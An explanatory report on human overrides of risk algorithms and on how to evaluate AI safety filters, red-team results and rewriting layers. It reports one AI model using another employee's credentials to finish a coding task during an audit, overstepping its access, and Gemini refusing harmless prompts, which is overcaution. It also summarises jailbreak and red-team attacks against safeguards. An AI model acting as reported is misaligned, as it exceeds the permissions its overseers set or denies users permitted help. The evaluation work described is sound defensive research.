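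Discretionary overrides did less damage, partly because they usually moved people by only one level. More than half of the officers' written reasons cited factors the PCRA had already counted, such as drug problems and criminal history, so an officer who raised someone's level because of a drug problem counted that problem twice. A 2022 study of young offenders, listed by the Quebec research centre CIRICS, similarly found that upward overrides were more common for people who already scored high on criminal history and attitudes. In another 36% of discretionary overrides in the federal data, officers gave a reason that the written policy covers, such as mental illness, so the two kinds of override overlap in practice.

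The rare downward overrides look better. Officers lowered 175 people to low risk, and 9.7% of them were rearrested within two years. Among people with discretionary overrides, the rearrest rate was 7.4% for those with an original PCRA rating of low and 20.6% for those with a rating of low/moderate. The officers seem to have been largely right about the people they moved down, although the 9.7% is based on only 17 rearrests. Downward adjustments to sales forecasts also did better than upward ones.

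However, lenient overrides do not always help. Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada who were on probation or had left custody. According to Cohen and colleagues, staff overrode 237 of their risk levels (6.5%), lowering 144 and raising 93, and the AUC for these people still fell. In Ohio, McCafferty (2015) found that overrides reduced accuracy among 11,008 young people, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

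### Bail judges and the minority who beat the algorithm

Overrides are easier to evaluate in bail decisions, because the law can limit judges to a single goal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases in a large American city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

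Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that the judge's strictness would not affect the result. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they assume the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from which defendants are released, not how many. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated this from the results of more lenient judges. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

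On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though the 69% is very uncertain (95% range about 41% to 97%). Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. This suggests that the defendants judges jailed were less risky, on average, than those they released, but the gap may be due to chance because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point.

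The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict that judge's results in the second half, so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. The Review of Economic Studies published Angelova and colleagues' paper in 2025 with the same main percentages.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, so the other information they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise.

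Some of this noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances as less important.

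It is hard to tell from a judge's background who will do well. Angelova and colleagues found that experience, sex, race and political party did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the study tested eight characteristics, so one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

### Exceptions to a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because half the firms' workers left within about three months, and the first weeks were paid training.

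Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The maximum is 24, from hiring all four yellows over all six greens, so the exception rate is 3/24, or 12.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

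A manager may have a high exception rate because they know a lot about applicants, or because they are biased or mistaken. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with 6–7% shorter stays among the workers hired. If knowledge were the main reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them should have found better workers. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

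Some applicants whom managers passed over were later hired by the same firm, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the reds hired first, and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired first, a difference that could be due to chance.

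Where Hoffman and colleagues could measure output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. There is therefore no sign that these managers accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The main weakness of the study by Hoffman and colleagues is that its data do not include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has declined appears to have made an exception. The results were similar when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. Some exceptions may also be right even if exceptions lead to worse hires on average.

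### Child-welfare staff and wrongly calculated scores

The best evidence for allowing overrides comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a screening tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

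In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a risk-scoring tool that for a time showed staff some wrong scores, because a fault entered zeros for some of its inputs. They later recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

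The staff could do this because they heard what the caller said and could look up the county records themselves. If the tool had counted no previous arrests for a parent whose record showed several, a worker had good reason to distrust a low score. This differs from the broken-leg argument, in which the formula works correctly but leaves out a decisive fact, because here the computer failed to supply a fact that the formula should have included.

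The finding is limited because most of the errors were small. A score also counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, regardless of what later happened to the child. The study therefore shows that staff can resist faulty scores, but not that they predict better than a working tool.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) adds that a larger share of the families under investigation received services after the county introduced the tool. It concludes that staff and tool together did better than either alone. A before-and-after comparison can support only the claim that staff did better with the tool than without it, because the county never let the tool decide by itself.

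A newer study shows why it is not enough for staff to resist a wrong score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of staff meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see a risk score. Those teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to ignore those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by arguing that the tool relied too much on a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

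Staff who dismiss every score they disagree with will reject correct warnings along with faulty ones. The Allegheny result is more encouraging because staff followed correct scores more often than wrong ones. Laboratory results are closer to those from Colorado. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm alone.

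### Fear of one kind of mistake

An officer who leaves a person at low risk may face blame if that person commits a serious crime, but few people will notice if the officer supervises someone too closely. This would explain why almost every federal override raised the risk level. According to Cohen and colleagues, many officers think the system should err on the side of caution with sex offences. In the bail study, pretrial staff also recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

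Elections seem to strengthen this fear. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

A recommendation can also make judges less cautious. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithmic recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright attributes the change to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation.

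Fear of blame can't fully explain bad overrides. A little under half of the bail judges' overrides were lenient, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm. A judge who weighs irrelevant facts can be too lenient as well as too harsh.

### Limiting overrides

Banning overrides could prevent harm if most of them do harm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the city they studied. But a ban would also stop judges who do better than the algorithm from overriding it, and staff may find ways around the ban. Cohen and colleagues warn that probation officers could manipulate the answers used to calculate a score until they get the risk level they want. The agency would then lose both the accurate score and the record of who had changed it.

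A milder option is to cap the number of overrides. Some developers of risk tools recommend an override rate of no more than 10%, and others 2–3%, but Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has worked out an ideal rate. A cap could help in settings like the hiring study, where managers who made more exceptions got worse results. Among the bail judges, however, the override rate did not predict performance, so a cap would restrict good and bad judges alike.

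Tracking each person's results would target the problem better, but it requires a lot of data. Even with almost 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could identify individual ones. One rule in an automatic layer may act on thousands of cases a week, so its record can build up much faster than a judge's.

### Rules with a goal other than prediction

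Defenders of policy overrides can argue that these were never meant to predict anything. Some probation officers raised people's risk levels because electronic monitoring or collecting fines made more work, not because they expected more crime. A fall in the AUC doesn't show that such overrides failed at their purpose, although recording workload in a separate category would keep the risk level accurate.

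Fairness may be another goal. Allegheny County adopted its screening tool partly to reduce racial bias, but the tool's recommendations differed more by race than the staff's final decisions did, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Overrides can also increase racial disparities. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites evidence that Kentucky judges were more likely to override low-risk scores when the defendant was Black. It also argues that advisers need discretion to respond to students' changing goals, and an accuracy score would not measure that benefit.

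The sex-offence rule was meant as a temporary precaution. Federal policy recommended the highest supervision level while officers assessed how dangerous each person was, and they were then supposed to lower it for those who did not need it. A sexual assault is also much worse than many of the offences that count as a new arrest, so close supervision could be worthwhile even if the probability of an assault is low.

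However, the precaution took up officers' time. In Cohen and colleagues' earlier study, officers moved about 1,270 people from low to high risk, most of them under the sex-offence rule. At two extra contacts a month each, that comes to roughly 2,500 contacts a month that could have gone to people with higher scores. Within a year, 0.6% of the people moved to high risk had been arrested for a violent offence, a category that includes sexual assault. The rate was the same for people whom officers had left at low risk. Arrests miss many sexual offences, so this doesn't prove that the precaution was useless, but it gives no evidence that the rule had identified a more dangerous group.

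The federal system later began requiring officers to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level, so they no longer need to place people at the highest level while they wait for information. The data in both federal studies end before this change, so they can't show whether officers' overrides became more accurate.

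## What do filter scores show about the safety of the deployed system?

Most published filter scores come from running a filter on a list of test prompts and comparing its decisions with labels. Such a score describes only one layer, while the harm that reaches users also depends on what the model would have answered, what the other layers do and how early a block happens.

### What the usual scores leave out

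| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or *recall* | Share of harmful requests that the filter flags | Harmless requests it flags, and whether the model would have answered the harmful ones |
| *Specificity* | Share of harmless requests that the filter lets through | Harmful requests it misses |
| *F1* | A balance of recall and *precision*, the share of flags that are correct | Which kind of error is more common |
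| Refusal rate | Share of requests that get no answer | Which component refused, and whether it should have |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that produce a harmful result | Attacks that nobody tried |

The filter in the first section's table flagged 16 of 20 harmful requests and 49 of 980 harmless ones, so its recall is 80% and its specificity 95%. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false positives + false negatives),

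which gives 32 / (32 + 49 + 4), or 38%. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the same filter would make 400 correct flags, 25 false positives and 100 false negatives, and its F1 would be 86%. Precision falls when harmful requests are rare, so F1 scores from test sets with different mixtures are not comparable.

Very different filters can also have the same F1. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Filter A flags all the harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones. Filter B flags 80 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Both have an F1 of 89%, but a helpline for children would probably prefer A, while a website for crime writers would probably prefer B.

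Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.01% on sensitive but harmless requests for Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback on. But Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond science questions when Vals AI tested it. Most of Anthropic's requests fell outside the new classifiers' subjects, and the company presumably did not count a question as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it after a fallback. The claude.ai system prompt made Fable 5 safer on harmful requests but raised its refusal rate on the harmless ones to 0.49%.

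An attack success rate depends on who or what judges whether the attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on two language models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Under one attack, the success rate based on human labels was 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a gap that chance could easily explain. Llama-3 looked safer when judged by a classifier from the HarmBench test suite (4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3), but less safe when judged by OpenAI's moderation model (3.5% and 7.7%). The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's model flagged 34 answers that humans had not labeled harmful, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

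A model used as a judge may also refuse to grade an answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those as failed attacks would have made each defence look 7 to 9 points better than it was.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If an attack has a 1% chance of success each time and the tries are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how the chance of at least one failure changes with the number of interactions. It also recommends stating whether a success rate counts individual responses or goals the attacker eventually reached.

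Anthropic has reported very different success rates for automated and human attacks. Its automated attacker, which could run the target model for up to 400 turns, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. In a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, people made about 100,000 attempts and completed two tasks, or 0.002% of attempts. The first rate is 2,500 times the second, partly because the 5% is a share of tasks and the 0.002% is a share of attempts.

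### Why a better filter score may not mean a safer system

Wu, Zhang and Yu (2026) argue that a better safeguard score does not by itself show that a deployment is safer. One successful attack proves that some harm remains, but proving that the system is safe requires evidence about the whole system, because a harmful result might come through a part the filter test did not cover.

A filter's detection rate can rise without making the system safer. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model would answer 200 and refuse 800. The old filter flags 900, including 150 of the 200 that the model would answer, so 50 harmful answers get out. The new filter flags 950, but the extra 50 are all requests that the model would have refused. The detection rate has risen from 90% to 95%, but 50 harmful answers still get out. This is a realistic worry because Karne found that monitors tend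 to flag what the model already declines.

If the developer had tested only the 200 requests that the model would answer, the detection rate would have been 75% both times.

Safeguards can differ widely in their effect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model. A guard model cut this rate to 3%, but five of six other safeguards left it between 69% and 79%, which is within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

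A security consultant and a criminal can send the same message, with the same explanation of why they need the answer, and a filter that reads only the message has to treat them alike, however good it is. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* proves that, for tasks with both good and bad uses, a safeguard cannot guarantee safety and also preserve the useful capability if attackers can reproduce all the evidence it relies on. A test set of labelled prompts cannot reveal this problem, because each prompt has the same label whoever sends it. The paper recommends adding credentials that are hard to copy and that predict how someone will use the answer. Anthropic's vetting of the partners who may use Mythos 5 is one such credential.

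### An end-to-end test of one filter

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, followed 970 prompts through complete systems. They used Jev to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, here whether a text is harmful.

With a single gate, Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or more. With a tiered gate, it blocked prompts at 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. Qwen answered the prompts in between, and Jev checked the answers. The harmful prompts came from two public sets, AdvBench and XSTest, and the safe ones came from XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming words.

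| | Model alone | Single gate | Tiered gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| AdvBench only (of 520) | 349 (67.1%) | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| XSTest only (of 200) | 178 (89.0%) | 15 (7.5%) | 37 (18.5%) |
| Safe prompts refused (of 250) | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The single gate blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 97%. But Qwen would have refused 188 of those 698 by itself, so the gate prevented 510 answers.

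The test set also affects the result. With the tiered gate, the system answered 0.6% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 18.5% of those in XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have seen almost no difference between the two gates.

A reply counts as "answered" here if Jev did not block it and it contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases, whether or not it was harmful. One of the authors read 40 of the unprotected model's answers to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful, which suggests that the true rate of harmful answers for the model alone was nearer 62% than 73%. The same correction may not apply to the gated systems, because the prompts that get past a filter are unusual. For example, the tiered gate let through an answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?" because Jev scored the answer's harm at only 0.01.

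The tiered gate answered 3.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the single gate and refused 6.8 points fewer of the safe ones. If 2% of real requests were harmful and requests otherwise resembled the test prompts, the tiered gate would be the better choice unless answering a harmful prompt was more than about 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If 20% were harmful, that threshold would be about 9 times.

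However, the tiers did not cause the lower refusal rate. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the single gate's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of safe prompts, like the tiered gate, and answered only 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with the tiered gate's 5.6%. After they tuned the tiered gate's thresholds as well, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts. But when they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the tiered design's advantage disappeared. Both designs refused 14.0% of safe prompts in that test, although they had refused 10% or less on the prompts used for tuning.

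Small changes in F1 came with larger changes in safety. One set of tuned thresholds raised the tiered system's average F1 for the harmful and safe classes only from 0.935 to 0.951, but it cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 without increasing wrongful refusals.

### Comparing guardrail models

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares filters from several developers on the same prompts. Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave every model, so others can repeat the test. It describes the analysis as independent, though it worked in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the models tested.

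Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat (typed by real users into a chatbot demonstration), 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe, so a filter with 80% recall and 95% specificity on both would have an F1 of about 65% on ToxicChat and 86% on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity separately, and these are more useful to a developer who knows which kind of error is worse.

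The comparison covers prompts only. Some of the models can also check answers, but Artificial Analysis left that part of their input empty. A filter's rank therefore doesn't show how well it would catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. The model WildGuard comes from the institute that made WildGuardTest, which may give it an advantage on that dataset. Scores on public test prompts generally overstate how well a filter will perform on new ones.

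Real products also give filters longer and messier text than these datasets contain. Many assistants, for example, retrieve documents and add them to the user's question. She et al. tested guardrails with and without such documents, on more than 6,000 harmful queries and on answers to them from eight language models. Adding documents reversed roughly a tenth of the verdicts. Adding more documents made little difference, but documents relevant to the query caused more reversals. Verdicts on safe queries changed too. Two general remedies helped only slightly, so a developer who plans to add documents to prompts should test the filter with documents attached.

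### When two filters miss the same requests

The value of a second filter depends on how many of the harmful requests missed by the first one it catches. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful requests (10% × 10%), or 10 in every 1,000, get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, the second filter adds nothing, and 100 in every 1,000 get through.

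The individual miss rates aren't enough to work out how many requests get past both filters. To find out, the developer has to run both filters on the same requests and count the ones that pass both. If the first filter misses 10% of requests and the second misses 40% of those, 4% get past both. Filters trained on similar data are likely to miss the same requests, such as those in a language that is rare in their training data.

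In the Jev study, Jev judged both the prompt and the answer, but the second check added only a little protection. It blocked seven of the 36 answers to harmful prompts it examined, which lowered the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%. It also blocked six harmless answers. Some of the 29 answers to harmful prompts that it let through were probably harmless, so not all of them were mistakes.

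When one filter decides what the next one examines, a harmful request gets through if either filter misses it. In Anthropic's cyber safeguard, for example, the second model checks only what the probe flags. If each stage misses 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 19% get through, compared with 10% if they miss the same requests. This arrangement reduces false positives and saves computing, but the developer has to make the probe sensitive enough to flag nearly everything harmful.

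When either of two filters can block a request, their mistakes on harmless requests accumulate. If each filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 9.75%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the layered system's refusal rate separately.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a developer runs 300 harmful requests and none gets through. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

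*p* = 3 / *n*.

If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Anthropic ran a private competition in which people made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and none succeeded. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, but only if the submissions were independent and resembled the attacks Anthropic worries about. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. One person's submissions tend to resemble each other, so the 2,000 may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that the programme was brief, restricted who could take part, and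 did not let participants use highly automated methods.

One outside partner tried 30 publicly known attacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests. But within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a new attack that got answers to such requests. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task, but it could not reliably complete one. Even a very large test with no failures against known attacks would not have predicted the new attack's success.

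Some developers build a statistical limit into the filter's design. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing the instructions given to a language model that serves as a filter. The method aims to find instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a limit set by the developer. Such a method must account for how many sets of instructions it tries. If a developer tests 50 sets and keeps one with no failures, that result may be due to luck, and the 3/*n* bound would be too low.

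### When the block comes too late

A detection rate normally counts a flag as a success however late it comes. On the browser-attack benchmark ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 99.3% of attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. According to Anthropic, the benchmark divides an attack into 16 measurable steps, from running the vulnerable code to taking full control. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed an average of more than 10 steps. The 99.3% figure does not show how many steps each attempt had completed before the safeguards flagged it.

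A block at turn 27 may prevent all the damage from an attack that needs 200 turns, but if the model can answer a question in one reply, a block one turn later prevents nothing. As a rough illustration, suppose a filter had a 1-in-27 chance of flagging an attack at each turn. It would catch almost every attack that lasted 300 turns, but 83% of attacks that needed five turns would finish without a flag. Real filters are more likely to react once an attack becomes obvious, so an average from long tasks is a poor guide to short ones.

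A more informative test would record which turn was blocked, what the model had already delivered, and what happened afterwards. In a product with fallback, a weaker model may continue the work, and Opus 4.8 completed between five and six of the 16 steps on its own.

### Auditing the model with and without its safeguards

Anthropic also uses an AI model as an investigator to test how its models behave in many situations. The investigator sets up a simulated scenario, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A third model then scores the transcript on several dozen measures, including cooperation with misuse, deception and reckless use of tools.

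The main audit in June 2026 tested the bare model, Mythos 5, in about 2,900 investigations. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of Fable 5 with its safeguards on, with about 440 investigations per model. More than half of the transcripts included a fallback, and Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8.

Fallbacks were far more common than in ordinary use because many scenarios involve attempts at misuse. The lower susceptibility is slightly surprising, since flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 itself. Opus 4.8 may be more cautious when it takes over a conversation that has already turned suspicious, or the safeguards may have sent it the subjects Mythos 5 is weaker on. The overall score is consistent with either explanation. With 440 investigations instead of 2,900, the margin of error is about two and a half times as wide,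 other things being equal.

The audit with safeguards on is the better guide to what the public can do with Fable 5. However, Opus 4.8 wrote part of more than half the transcripts, so the audit would be a poor measure of the underlying model's character. A model with bad tendencies could look good if a better-behaved one often replaced it.

Those tendencies matter wherever the safeguards do not act. Partners use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and most ordinary conversations with Fable 5 never trigger a classifier. Many kinds of bad behaviour also fall outside the few subjects the classifiers cover. For example, a filter for biology questions would not have reacted when Mythos 5, in one session of the main audit, used another employee's credentials to finish a coding task after noting in its reasoning that this was ethically questionable.

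Testing only the model without its added layers would miss problems that arise from combining them, such as a fallback model misreading a half-finished task. When Anthropic assessed the risk of Fable 5 undermining work at other AI developers or in governments, it treated the system's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The proportions change whenever Anthropic retrains a classifier, so the smaller audit of the combined system goes out of date sooner than the main one.

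## What goes wrong when a layer rewrites prompts or outputs?

A rewriting layer can introduce an error even when it was right to act, so an evaluator has to check the new text as well as the decision to intervene. When a filter blocks an answer, the evaluator mainly has to check that decision. Users notice a wrongful refusal and may complain, but they may never discover a wrong number in a fluent rewritten answer. Developers therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal bad rewrites.

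Layers that rewrite the prompt are even harder to test. The model answers only the altered prompt, so the developer has no base output unless they also run the original prompt in a shadow test. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer needs several answers to each prompt to tell the effect of the rewrite from chance variation.

### Four checks on a rewritten answer

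Suppose someone asks a household assistant how to remove mould from bathroom tiles. The model answers: "Mix 100 ml of bleach into 1 litre of water. Open a window and wear gloves. Leave it on for ten minutes, then rinse. For stubborn patches, add ammonia." The last sentence is dangerous because mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas.

A layer flags the answer, and a second model rewrites it: "Mix 1 litre of bleach into 100 ml of water. Wear gloves. Leave it on for ten minutes, then rinse. Doctors recommend repeating this every week."

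| Check | Result here | How to check many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harmful part gone? | Yes, the ammonia is gone | Use a different filter from the one that triggered the rewrite, and have people read a sample |
| Does the rewrite keep the meaning? | No, the advice to open a window is missing | List the instructions in each version and compare them |
| Are facts, numbers and code still correct? | No, the mixture is ten times as strong | Compare the numbers automatically, and run any code on the same tests before and after |
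| Did the layer add anything? | Yes, a medical recommendation with no source | Look for claims that have no counterpart in the original |

A filter that looks for dangerous mixtures would pass this rewrite, and so might a reader who judged only whether it was clear and helpful. But a user who followed it would spread almost undiluted bleach in a closed room. Deleting the last sentence of the original would have been enough. Layers that only delete text, or replace it with a visible tag as Bedrock does with names, are easier to check because they can lose information but can't add any.

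Comparing the original answer with the rewrite shows only what the layer changed. If the original quantities were wrong, a faithful rewrite would repeat the mistake, so some answers also need checking against an outside source. The comparison should also include harmless answers that the layer rewrote by mistake. These had no harmful part to remove, so rewriting couldn't make them safer and may have made them worse.

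### Does rewriting make answers less useful?

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared rewriting with asking the model again. They gave 1,200 prompts on six subjects, including healthcare, law and programming, to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and obtained 4,276 usable answers. An automated evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy and transparency. Overall, 426 answers (about 10%) scored below 7.

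Verma and colleagues tried three remedies on these 426 answers, allowing up to three attempts each. In *block-and-retry*, the system discarded the answer and asked again without saying what was wrong. In *server-side rewriting*, a separate model tuned for safety rewrote the answer using the evaluator's criticisms. In *self-repair*, the model that wrote the answer revised it using the same kind of criticism.

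| Remedy | Answers that then passed | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original answers) | 0% | 4.70 |
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Server-side rewriting | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 4.78 |

Server-side rewriting got almost every answer past the evaluator but cut usefulness by 22.3%. Verma and colleagues measured usefulness by having GPT-5.2 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, specificity, completeness, tone and how easily a user could act on it, then averaging the five ratings. GPT-5.2 was also one of the four models that wrote the answers.

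None of the five ratings measures accuracy, so the mould rewrite might have scored well. The evaluator does score factual accuracy, as part of a quality called reliability, but its criticisms also guided the rewrites. A rewriting model can learn from those criticisms which answers the evaluator scores highly, so the 96.9% pass rate is weak evidence that the answers improved. Code made up 41% of the failing answers, and rating how useful code seems can't replace running it.

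Most of the failing answers were probably not dangerous. Only 0.9% of answers failed on safety, while more than 80% failed on each of transparency, accountability and inclusivity. These three qualities cover practices such as citing sources and including different perspectives. When Verma and colleagues left them out, self-repair succeeded for 86.6% of answers and block-and-retry for 79.8%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about improving ordinary answers than about making harmful ones safe.

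Self-repair did not lower average usefulness, but it made some answers worse. Verma and colleagues report a "regression rate" of 12.4%, meaning that 21 of the 169 answers that still failed after self-repair had become worse. Those 21 are 4.9% of all 426 answers. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out any answer that passed the evaluator but lost a correct fact during self-repair.

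All three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the scoring software, so they have an interest in showing that rewriting works better than blocking. They acknowledge that their evaluator may be biased and recommend comparing its scores with human judgements.

### Revising an agent's plan before it acts

Verma and colleagues also tested agents that could use tools to make payments, open health records or change files. They ran 400 scenarios on each of the four models. The evaluator checked each tool call before the agent carried it out. In one version of the test, the evaluator also sent its objections back to the agent so that the agent could revise its plan.

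With this version, the rate of unsafe tool calls fell from 10.6% to 7.1%. Agents completed 71.3% of tasks, compared with 70.2% without any guardrail, so the guardrail did not measurably reduce task completion. But agents revised their plans in only 31 of 1,600 runs, so the completion rate mostly reflects runs without a revision. Checking tool calls without asking for a new plan had already lowered the unsafe rate to 7.7%, and the further drop to 7.1% could easily be due to chance.

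None of the 31 revisions led to a different unsafe tool call. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that revising plans is safer than rewriting text, but 31 cases are too few to show it. If revisions failed 4.9% of the time, as self-repair did, there would still be about a 21% chance of no failures in 31 attempts.

A better reason to expect revised plans to be easier to check is that tool calls have fixed parts, unlike rewritten paragraphs. Each call has a name and a few values, such as a refund of $40 to a particular customer. Software can compare these before and after a revision, and the developer can see whether the agent still did what the customer asked.

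### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

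Gemini's tuning worked badly for prompts that asked for particular kinds of people. Raghavan's examples include "a white veterinarian with a dog" and people in specific cultural or historical settings. Gemini produced some images that were historically inaccurate or offensive. It also became more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

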